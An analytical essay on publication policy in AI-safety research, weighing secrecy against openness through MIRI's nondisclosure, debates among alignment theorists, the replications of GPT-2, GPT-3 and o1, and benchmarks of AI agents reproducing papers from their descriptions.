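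The claim that the work was too obscure for outsiders to use is in some tension with the claim that it was too risky to release. Soares conceded that machine-learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction", MIRI's theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. MIRI had nevertheless checked anxiously whether the theory was dangerous before publishing it in 2016. The two claims are consistent if the danger is many years away, but the policy is then very hard to test, because MIRI would expect years without harm whether or not the danger was real.

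Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. It would make it harder for MIRI to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism, and outsiders working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. Others might also waste effort rediscovering results MIRI had already found. He was least worried about slowing down other researchers, because most of those he met misunderstood MIRI's papers anyway. Six months later, *2018 in Review* (2019) described nondisclosure as MIRI's overall research policy.

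### Inside the information bubble

In late 2020, MIRI said that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had gone less well than it hoped, and moved away from them. Outsiders can't check whether secrecy was part of the reason. The best account of working under MIRI's secrecy is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue about a later project. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 in a small team that Soares mentored.

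The team had one "info bubble". Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but anything that came from Soares stayed inside unless he approved its release. The rule was hard to follow because the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought. Before sharing an idea, members would have had to work out which parts came from Soares, which discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he considered them close to insights about capabilities.

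Kwa concluded that "we were overly cautious with infosec". The theory behind the caution was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that helped with both alignment and capabilities, and that it would spread from MIRI to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this, and after a year the team had no impressive results to protect.

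Kwa also said that working privately had delayed useful criticism. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had once worked at MIRI, Shlegeris found enough problems with their plan that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa proposed instead to work publicly until the results start to look impressive and then go private, because he thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once.

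A colleague, Jeremy Gillen, found the secrecy "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other period of his life. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and said poor communication with Soares had roughly halved its speed. Soares added that he had agreed only reluctantly to mentor the group and had warned them he would have little time.

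The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate because the team was inexperienced, the problems were extremely vague, and the team's mentor was available one week in six. Kwa thought access to all of Soares's ideas would probably have helped but wasn't sure. His point about criticism is stronger because it applies even if the project was bad, since outside criticism can end a bad project early.

### Soares on research that cannot be hurried

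Some alignment researchers defend work that also advances capabilities by saying that it helps alignment more. Soares rejected this in 2022 with an argument about serial time, the calendar years that a chain of discoveries needs however many people work on it. He imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

| Part of the work | How it divides | Shortest time to finish |
|---|---|---|
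| 900 person-years | Independent pieces of 5 years each | 5 years, with 180 people |
| 100 person-years | Four pieces of 25 years each | 25 years, with any number of people |

If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. But suppose someone publishes work that completes all 900 person-years of the first part and brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives in year 24, a year before the researchers can finish the slow pieces, so they fail despite having done more than nine-tenths of the work.

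Soares thought that finding the right concepts is the slow part. In his view, a generation of researchers often has to learn slightly wrong ideas before somebody young enough sees past them. Studying how existing models behave is faster because many people can do it at once.

The toy model is persuasive about the kind of loss but gives little indication of its size. Losing two years does no harm if AGI is 40 years away, and makes no difference if it is 20 years away because the slow work would not have finished anyway. The chance of success falls by the probability that AGI would otherwise have arrived between years 25 and 27. With an invented probability of 3% for each of those years, the chance falls by 6 percentage points. The model also assumes plenty of researchers. If there were only 30, the 900 person-years of work would take 30 years and become the bottleneck, and a publication that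 helped them could justify losing two years.

Commenters on the argument questioned whether alignment needs a deep theory. Developers might instead use practical methods that are just good enough to align the next system, then use that system to help align the one after it. If so, more of the work can be done in parallel, and being slightly behind in theory is not fatal.

Paul Christiano reached a much more relaxed conclusion with a different model, quoted in *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*. Let A be the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers, and B the amount they speed up capabilities as a fraction of what they would achieve by trying to. Let C be the harm of a month's faster capabilities divided by the benefit of a month's faster safety research. Then

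harm / benefit = A × B × C

Christiano suggested 1% to 10% for A, 10% for B and 10 for C, which makes the harm between 1% and 10% of the benefit. For the harm to outweigh the benefit, C would have to be at least 100. Soares's view implies that C could be that high, since a lost month of serial time may be impossible to recover. The model also describes the average for a whole field, and one unusual paper could be far worse.

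Soares wanted more people to do strange, theoretical work, provided they didn't publish any large advance. He thought such work had a low chance of bringing AGI much closer. Mainstream work was more likely to bring AGI closer, but only slightly, because somebody else was more likely to have the same idea a few months or years later.

### Leake's call to stop publishing ideas

Tamsin Leake, another alignment theorist, went further in 2024 and asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights or research about AI altogether. More people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have much more money, so Leake expected them to get more out of almost any insight. And a slightly altered plan for an aligned superintelligence is a plan for an unaligned one, so results rarely help only one side.

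Leake wanted trusted researchers to share ideas privately, but admitted that no infrastructure for this existed. Leake suggested that anyone who found silence too difficult could stop thinking about AI and play a computer game instead. Leake approved of publishing posts that teach people to reason better or persuade capabilities researchers to stop. OpenAI's history casts doubt on that exception, since its founders read posts and a book with much the same purpose.

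One reply said that Leake overvalued ideas, because researchers at AI companies hear far more proposals than they can try but don't know which are correct. They ignore nearly all proposals that have no experiments or respected name behind them. Another reply added that people far from the research frontier tend to overestimate how new their insights are, and that those too frightened to test their insights never find out.

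Collins's laser builder made the same point about knowing that the laser could fire. It suggests that publishing an untested idea is fairly safe, but publishing proof that it works is not, even without the code. Untested ideas are also less useful to safety researchers, who can't tell which ones are correct either.

The broadest attack on withholding came earlier, in October 2023. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argued that alignment researchers had become so afraid of speeding up AI that they were paralysed. According to the post, secrecy slows AI only slightly, but it stops researchers from correcting one another and cuts them off from the people who build the most advanced systems, who then never see the safety research. The post also argued that nobody can learn how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about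 how to build a general intelligence, so researchers who avoid every topic that touches on capabilities will avoid the most promising ones.

That last argument is a good one against choosing only harmless topics but a weaker one against secrecy, because a researcher can study a dangerous topic and keep the work secret. Soares said that working in private made this possible at MIRI.

Caution about publishing seems to hold newcomers back a great deal. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* urged people to assess the risks of their work before publishing, but a note added later withdrew much of the advice. The writer had been too new to the field to judge which results were dangerous, and now thought that trying never to advance capabilities even slightly had slowed their own progress. Neel Nanda had made that criticism in the comments. Another commenter, who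 believed that the alignment field had done serious harm by speeding up AI, agreed with him and worried instead about people who had spent years on the central problems and had begun to make progress.

### Whether obscure work stays obscure

John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of abstraction, proposed a simpler defence in 2022, which is that nobody cares about new research by default. He reckoned that typically no one makes any effort to use it. Turning theory into something practical takes at least months and often needs further insights, so engineers wait for a flashy demonstration. A theorist who gives no demonstrations and isn't famous outside the field can therefore publish most things safely. Wentworth would still keep to himself any result that would directly and immediately improve capabilities.

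Another commenter worried about a researcher who publishes 95% of an important discovery before noticing the danger. Wentworth guessed that this would cut about 10% off the time until an outsider put the idea to use, and that publishing the discovery in full, but without a demonstration, would cut about 20%. He compared a discovery published without a demonstration to a finished software library that nobody has heard of. If these guesses are right, the written idea matters much less than the demonstration.

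Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AGI might work, was unconvinced. He worried about the few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before it becomes popular, not the many engineers who follow fashion. If a train holds the record for the fastest vehicle, most people read about better trains, but someone trying to build the first rocket searches an obscure literature for tiles that can survive the heat. That reader doesn't need a demonstration, because he already knows what is missing.

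Wentworth conceded that this applied to his own work, because so little technical research on abstraction existed that anyone looking for it would probably find his. Another participant thought the defence was self-defeating, because a result nobody cares about can't help alignment either, and attracting enough talent to solve the problem requires the attention Wentworth hoped to avoid.

The founding of DeepMind supports Byrnes's concern about a few technical pioneers reading such work. Legg sought out AIXI when few people cared about it, and within two years of his thesis he was starting DeepMind. Logical induction supports Wentworth's view of published results, since the theorem was public for years without machine-learning researchers using it. The pioneers Byrnes feared may still be the main risk, but the belief that AGI was possible and important has demonstrably spread furthest.

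Going silent can reveal that researchers have found something important if people are already watching them. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he cited the silence in a letter urging Stalin to start a bomb project. MIRI's silence revealed less because it covered almost everything and MIRI had announced it. Wentworth's theorist, who publishes freely until finding something important, would reveal more by going silent.

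### Waiting for somebody else to publish

Byrnes rejected both a general ban on publishing and general openness. In his reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, he described one common case in which he doesn't publish an idea: it matters only if it is true, and if it is true, anyone building AGI will have to discover it. If the idea is right, someone else will eventually publish it, and then he can discuss it and its implications. Meanwhile he may keep working on it alone. He called this "a clear win". For other ideas, he weighs the pros and cons of publishing case by case, which he finds stressful, and he expects never to know whether he chose correctly.

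An advantage of the rule is that the secrecy ends automatically once someone else publishes. But a company that finds the idea may keep it as a trade secret, and then Byrnes and the other safety researchers who need the idea keep waiting.

Withholding an idea also delays the research that must come after it. If an idea is the first step in a 25-year chain of alignment research, holding it for five years delays the rest of the chain by five years, and no later effort can recover that time, unless Byrnes can do the next steps alone. The rule works best for ideas whose safety applications are quick to develop once AGI is close. It works badly for the slow conceptual research that Soares thought most important, yet MIRI withheld that research.

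### MIRI and other theorists since 2025

In 2018, Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field and wanted only to solve the technical problem. By 2025, MIRI had mostly given up on solving it in time and turned to persuading the public. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They also wanted governments to ban the publication of research on more powerful and efficient AI methods. Such a ban would address one objection to voluntary secrecy, which is that it restrains only people who already care about the risk.

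Some theorists have moved towards publishing more. Abram Demski argued for this in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025). Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, was replying partly to a colleague who feared that future AIs would read everything safety researchers publish. If the colleague is right, much of the protection in Wentworth's model would disappear, because an AI in training can read papers that no person would open.

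Demski was more worried about "slop", output that is convincing but wrong. An AI company might ask its models how to align a superintelligence, receive a plausible answer with a hidden flaw, and go ahead. His evidence was that models of the time produced mathematical proofs whose errors took him longer and longer to find. Models have since become far better at proofs, helped by programs that can check every step, but his worry still applies because no program can check a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

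He suggested that ideas from logical induction might make AI reasoning more coherent, and that researchers should perhaps develop and publish such improvements. He acknowledged that several people he knew had long considered this dangerous, because mainstream AI researchers might use ideas from the theorem to make their systems more capable. MIRI had once checked the work for hidden risks, but he, one of its own theorists, now saw its potential to improve AI as a possible reason to publish. Redwood Research's February 2026 proposal to speed up selected abilities rests on similar reasoning.

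Byrnes objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work well, so reducing slop means making AI more powerful. He argued that if a publication brings helpful and dangerous abilities forward equally, by six months for example, safety researchers gain nothing, because they could get the same tools by waiting. He supported improvements that help safety research without removing the main obstacles to dangerous AI, but thought this category was narrower than Demski's.

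Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model's scores now, but its long-term effects are much harder to check. A sloppy AI could therefore be good at improving itself and still be wrong about whether the result was safe. The benefit of fixing this depends on what companies do when a more honest model's answer is "I don't know." Demski granted that sharing almost any insight about capabilities with the leading laboratories would be a mistake if they would go ahead regardless of their own AI's safety assessment.

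## How fast others rebuilt GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 from descriptions

Wentworth and Byrnes disagreed about how readily outsiders turn a written idea into something that works, and both were guessing. Three of OpenAI's language models show how long this has taken in practice. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 but held back the largest version, published a detailed paper on GPT-3 without the model, and let people use o1 but said little about its training. None of the three was safety research, but outsiders badly wanted each of them and had to rebuild it from something less than working code.

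### GPT-2 and two attempts by students

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and warned that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released the model in stages, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts. In February, OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and released the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

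Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in June. According to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), building it took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800, although he had never worked with a transformer before. Google lent him the specialised chips for the main training run for free. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

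The model performed poorly, even though Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had kept his code as close to the paper as he could. In an *Addendum* he reported a perplexity of 43.8 on one standard test, against 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109.5 against 8.6 on another. The paper had left out several details he needed, such as how OpenAI changed the learning rate during training and how it joined separate texts together. He had also used a different optimiser because OpenAI's would not fit in his chips' memory. He thought he had found the faults and could fix them easily, but he decided not to release anything, partly because someone could use even a weak model as a shortcut to a stronger one.

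Two master's students at Brown University did better in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, released a model of the same size with perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The students had no experience of language modelling either, and the computing, which Google again provided, would have cost about $50,000. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, and the students tried several times to ask its researchers for details but couldn't reach them.

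The Brown students made up for the missing details by starting from the code for Grover, a text generator that University of Washington researchers had built to study machine-written fake news and defend against it. They kept most of Grover's settings. Two attempts are weak evidence, but the contrast resembles the one among Collins's laser builders: Leahy worked from a description and fell short, while the students had a working program for a similar model. Keeping its training code private gained OpenAI little once another group, working on defense, had published a close substitute.

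The cost of training was a temporary obstacle. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that he could train a model as good as GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), which reports the announcement, puts OpenAI's cost in 2019 at $43,000, so the cost has halved roughly every nine months.

### GPT-3 and the companies that already had the means

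GPT-3, published in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Its paper gave the architecture, training process and settings, but outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's interface. Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), using nine case studies and exchanges with about 30 experts. Many of his figures are best guesses, with ranges that often span a factor of ten.

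DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but didn't publish it until December 2021. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have published it nine months sooner and held back partly to delay wide access. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, took 23 months. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average, and Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

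Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimates that, including experiments and failed runs, OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3 and Meta spent about $6 million on OPT. Newer chips explain much of the difference. Skill was the next obstacle, and a team could partly make up for a lack of one with more of the other. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3. With $10 million, a team had room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

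Published detail made a smaller difference. Cottier estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's settings saves about 8% of the computing cost of a replication, and using them shortened EleutherAI's project by about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months (range one to six months) but Meta by only about two weeks (range one to six weeks). These ranges are wide, but the figures provide an estimate of an imbalance between small groups and large companies that had so far only been assumed.

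DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers they needed. Cottier thinks they lacked only the knowledge of how useful models like GPT-3 were and how predictably such models improved with size. Once they had seen GPT-3's results, the other details OpenAI published made no significant difference to them. Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, another group would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. To slow its strongest rivals, OpenAI would have had to hide the result itself, which would probably have delayed them by about half a year.

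### o1 and the recipe DeepSeek had to find

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. People could use it and measure its performance, but OpenAI did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025, and it matched o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks, according to *How far behind are open models* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview on a set of tests. On that scale, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an update in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

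DeepSeek's researchers had to work out which rewards to use, after trying process rewards without success, and also the order of training. *DeepSeek-R1* and a survey since updated to cover it, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describe the sequence that fixed R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning:

1. The team trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
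2. Reinforcement learning followed, with simple rules that rewarded correct answers, the right format and keeping to one language.
3. The model wrote many solutions, and the team kept the best, mixed them with examples of other kinds of writing and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered every kind of request and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

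The survey explains that DeepSeek could use learned rewards in the last stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. These rewards come from reward models like those used in RLHF, so DeepSeek could take that part of the method from published research. The rest took experiments, and DeepSeek would not have known which ones to run just from knowing that o1 worked.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses o1 as an example of a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough and others realise that they can do it too and put effort into it. Several laboratories followed o1 within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

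It is hard to tell how much o1 sped up DeepSeek, because DeepSeek may already have been working on a reasoning model. OpenAI had published its work on process supervision and hired Noam Brown, and Cloutier and colleagues say both pointed towards reasoning models. They add that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. If DeepSeek was well advanced by September, o1 may have sped it up by only a few weeks.

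### Why the three delays do not form a ranking

| Release | What OpenAI disclosed | First comparable model | Months | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and the smallest version; larger versions in stages | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 | Computing time and missing details of the training and data |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A detailed paper and paid access | Gopher, December 2020 (private for a year); OPT-175B, May 2022 | 7; 23 | For DeepMind, seeing that it was worth doing; for most others, computing power |
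| o1-preview, September 2024 | A model people could use, with little about its training | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (or its May update) | 4.3 (or 8.5) | Finding a training recipe that worked |

The releases in the table differed in too many ways besides disclosure to show that others catch up faster when a developer discloses less. The people trying to rebuild GPT-2 were students with borrowed chips. Matching GPT-3 required training a huge network from the beginning. By 2024 many well-funded companies were competing, and DeepSeek only had to add reasoning to V3, a strong base model it already had.

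The choice of end point is also arbitrary. Gopher took seven months if we count until DeepMind had the model, but about 19 if we count until outsiders learned of it. Leahy built a model the size of GPT-2 in only four months, but it was much worse than GPT-2.

Comparisons within one case are safer than comparisons across cases. DeepMind, Meta and EleutherAI all had the same GPT-3 paper, and their results ranged from a better model in seven months to no comparable model after two years. In that case, what readers already had mattered far more than what OpenAI told them. In the o1 case, hiding the method could have delayed DeepSeek by at most 4.3 months, or 8.5 on the stricter test. That was the whole delay, and some of it would have remained even if OpenAI had published everything, because DeepSeek would still have had to train the model.

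These cases support Wentworth's view that a demonstration draws in more people than a written idea does. They also suggest that publishing a striking safety result without its method may not keep the method from the largest companies, which may need only to know that the effort will succeed.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and the public later. Opponents of the staged release also cited this practice. Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that the delay is often only about a month.

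Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that either side should have borrowed so much from that field. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For attackers, two questions matter:

- Would they have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another?
- Can they understand it and put it to use, and how much else would they need?

The same questions apply to defenders, but knowledge alone does not protect anyone. Protection also depends on how many people will work on a defence once they hear of the danger, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to spread.

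Software flaws do well on these tests because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks do badly because their flaws can be much harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The imbalance is extreme for nuclear weapons, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker.

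Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often closer to the locks, because people can use it to exploit social habits. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detectors help less than they might seem to, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can use it to choose what to send. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

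The contrast they drew with software has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, researchers used an open model, GLM-5.3, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

The framework supports holding back the largest GPT-2 model at first. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as states. States could probably have rebuilt the model. The amateurs OpenAI watched on public forums talked about misusing it but understood little about machine learning. The weights would therefore have helped the middle group most.

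Defenders could do a lot without the weights. In May OpenAI released a collection of text generated by all four versions, which anyone could use to train a detector. Social media companies such as Facebook also had their own AI researchers. For closer study, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger models under agreements that banned commercial use and let OpenAI review their papers 30 days before submission. This was an early form of tiered access, and OpenAI found it slow because each partner wanted different terms.

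The argument for waiting became much weaker in August, when anyone could download the students' model. Leahy had withheld his model after talking to other researchers, but this had little effect once another team disagreed and released its own. OpenAI itself wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy because determined people could replicate the model.

It is unclear whether the delay did any good. OpenAI found no large-scale misuse, but it could not observe what states were doing, and a lack of misuse could mean either that the policy worked or that the model was harmless.

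### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers still hold back the weights of their best models, so the lag between those models and the best models anyone can download is a rough measure of how much time defenders have. Estimates of this lag for 2025 and 2026 range from about three to ten months.

At the low end, Epoch AI put the lag of open models behind closed ones at three months in October 2025, using an index of many benchmarks. By May 2026 it had raised this to an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached on 17 benchmarks. It found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions or very similar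 ones. But evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the private questions secret, and faults in the hosting may lower the models' scores.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI put six to seven months behind the closed models.

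It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find that open developers take half as long to catch up in each new era, and that Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But they measure how long the first leading model of an era stays ahead, and closed developers may have released something much better by the time it is passed. A trend across three eras is also weak evidence. They admit that they still use Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

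Secrecy explains only part of the lag. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, so open developers would trail even if every method were public. But they can catch up without any publication by training their own models on the answers of closed ones. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this could cut the computing power needed several-fold, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. Letting people use a model can therefore help rivals build their own, besides showing them that it works.

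The lag also affects safety researchers. Some of their work requires a model's weights, as AISI points out, so researchers outside the leading companies often have to wait for an open model of similar ability.

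## How well AI agents turn hints, papers and code into working results

The students and companies that rebuilt OpenAI's models took months, partly because many of them lacked experienced engineers. AI agents now do a growing share of that work. If an agent could turn any paper into a working program overnight, withholding the program would cause almost no delay. Agents also make better experiments possible, because researchers can give one AI model the same result in several forms and start it afresh each time, while a human engineer can't forget code she has already read.

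### Rebuilding 255 papers by hand

The human baseline comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), in which Raff describes his attempts to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

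Raff then tested which of 26 features of a paper were related to success. Readability, which he measured by how often he had to reread a paper before he could program its method, had the strongest relationship. The pseudocode, the stated settings and the computing power a paper required were also related to success, but the year of publication, the number of proofs and the existence of public code were not. Raff never opened that code, so his results don't show how useful it was. They do suggest that papers with public code aren't much easier to rebuild from the text.

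*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that Raff reproduced 85% of results when the authors helped and 4% when they did not answer his emails. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, which would exaggerate the effect. But some of the gap is probably due to tacit knowledge that the authors left out of the paper and could supply in a reply. If so, a researcher can create tiered access with little effort by publishing only a paper and answering questions from people she trusts.

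Having the code doesn't guarantee success either. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reviews 28 attempts from a 2022 reproducibility challenge in which human teams had both the code and the data. Ten of the papers were only partly reproducible, and the other 64% were fully reproducible, which is almost the same as Raff's rate without code. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the challenge counted a paper as fully reproducible only if every main claim held.

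### Pseudocode and prose in a race to train GPT-2

The closest thing to a controlled test of different forms of publishing research comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a hobbyists' competition. Entrants train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on one machine with eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Some of their tricks have since proved useful elsewhere, such as Muon, an optimiser that also helps to train much larger models.

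Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks for AI agents. In each task the agent received the complete program behind one record and had to match the next. It worked either without a hint or with the improvement described in pseudocode, plain text, a miniature paper, or a combination of these. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

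They scored each attempt by the fraction of the speed-up it recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

As a hypothetical example, if the old record were 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that cut training to 9.2 minutes would save 0.8 of a possible 2 minutes and score 40%. An agent that changed nothing would score 0%, and one that slowed training to 10.5 minutes would score −25%.

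The table averages the results over the five search strategies that the researchers tried, which are different ways of organising an agent's repeated attempts.

| Model | Pseudocode | Text description | Miniature paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

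Without hints, no model recovered more than 20% on average. This condition roughly measures independent rediscovery, since the agent had to find an improvement by itself.

Only OpenAI's o3-mini produced results that clearly support the hope that prose slows readers down. It recovered 40% to 43% with pseudocode, whichever search strategy it used, and only 12% to 26% with either form of prose. With a prose description of the improvement, o3-mini may have done little better than it would have by searching for one unaided. The pseudocode probably helped because an agent that already has a working program mainly has to identify which lines to change.

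The other models don't show this pattern. Gemini did about equally well with every form, and Claude did best with the miniature paper. R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote code that crashed. Yet R1 did far better with all three hints together, while o3-mini usually did worse when prose accompanied the pseudocode. The four language models differed in which form helped them most, even though they all date from the same few months of 2025. A publisher could expect one form to slow all capability researchers and help all safety researchers only if those readers were much more uniform than these models.

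More information could also lower scores. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software component probably too new to have been in the training data for o3-mini and R1. When the researchers gave the models an article explaining it, with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

The best evidence in favour of withholding code comes from a smaller experiment in which o3-mini, given all three hints, had to start each task from whatever it had built in the previous one instead of from the official program as usual. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the official program, it recovered 60% of the second. Errors in rebuilding one result therefore carried over to the next, so withholding code may delay a reader much more over a series of papers than the results for any single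 paper would suggest.

### A hundred recent papers, with and without code

The speedrun agents always had a working program to modify, but an agent that starts from a published paper may have no code to run. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one result to reproduce, a margin of error and a budget of computing time. For example, one paper on adapting an image model reported 79.42% accuracy on a standard image test, and the agent had to reach that figure in an experiment it ran itself. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every run from its logs and outputs and treated the agent's own account as unproven.

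The agents received the paper and whatever its authors had released.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the finished model | 41% (14 of 34 papers) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code, but public data | Write the program, train and run | 15% (5 of 33) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best of the four agents in the first two groups, with success rates of 41% and 27%. In the third group it fell to 12%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was best. The drop from 41% to 12% is too large to put down to chance, but the drop from 41% to 27% could be due to chance. The weights made little difference for the other three agents, as each one's success rates in the first two groups were within nine percentage points of each other. This may be because every agent had enough computing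 time to train the models itself.

Researchers chose what to release with each of the 100 papers, so this was not a random trial. Papers without code may be harder to reproduce for some other reason, such as a more complicated method. Raff's results are some evidence against this, since papers with public code were no easier for him to reproduce when he ignored the code. But he was one reader working on older papers. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would raise their scores only for papers that had code. A fairer test would take papers that come with code and hide it from half of the agents at random.

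Even with the code, data and weights, the best agent failed on most papers. Computing time was seldom the reason, as failed runs used on average only 29% of their budget. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of those 63 runs, 38 were on papers without code. Successful agents usually ran the authors' main program. When they had to rebuild something, they checked that it reproduced a number from the paper before running the full experiment.

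An agent can test its own program against the numbers in a paper, so detailed results partly make up for missing code. A bare concept or theorem usually offers no such check. Salunkhe and colleagues compare their agents' early stopping with behaviour in another benchmark, MirrorCode, where agents rebuild a whole program by watching what the original does and can query it at every step. A company that keeps its code private but sells access to the product gives its rivals a similar opportunity, as OpenAI did with o1.

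The 15% figure probably underestimates what a determined reader could do in late 2026. To save money, the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and each agent tried each paper only once. A run cost about $12 on average. If runs on papers without code cost about the same, each of the 13 successes in 132 attempts on those papers cost roughly $120, which is trivial for a company and affordable for most students.

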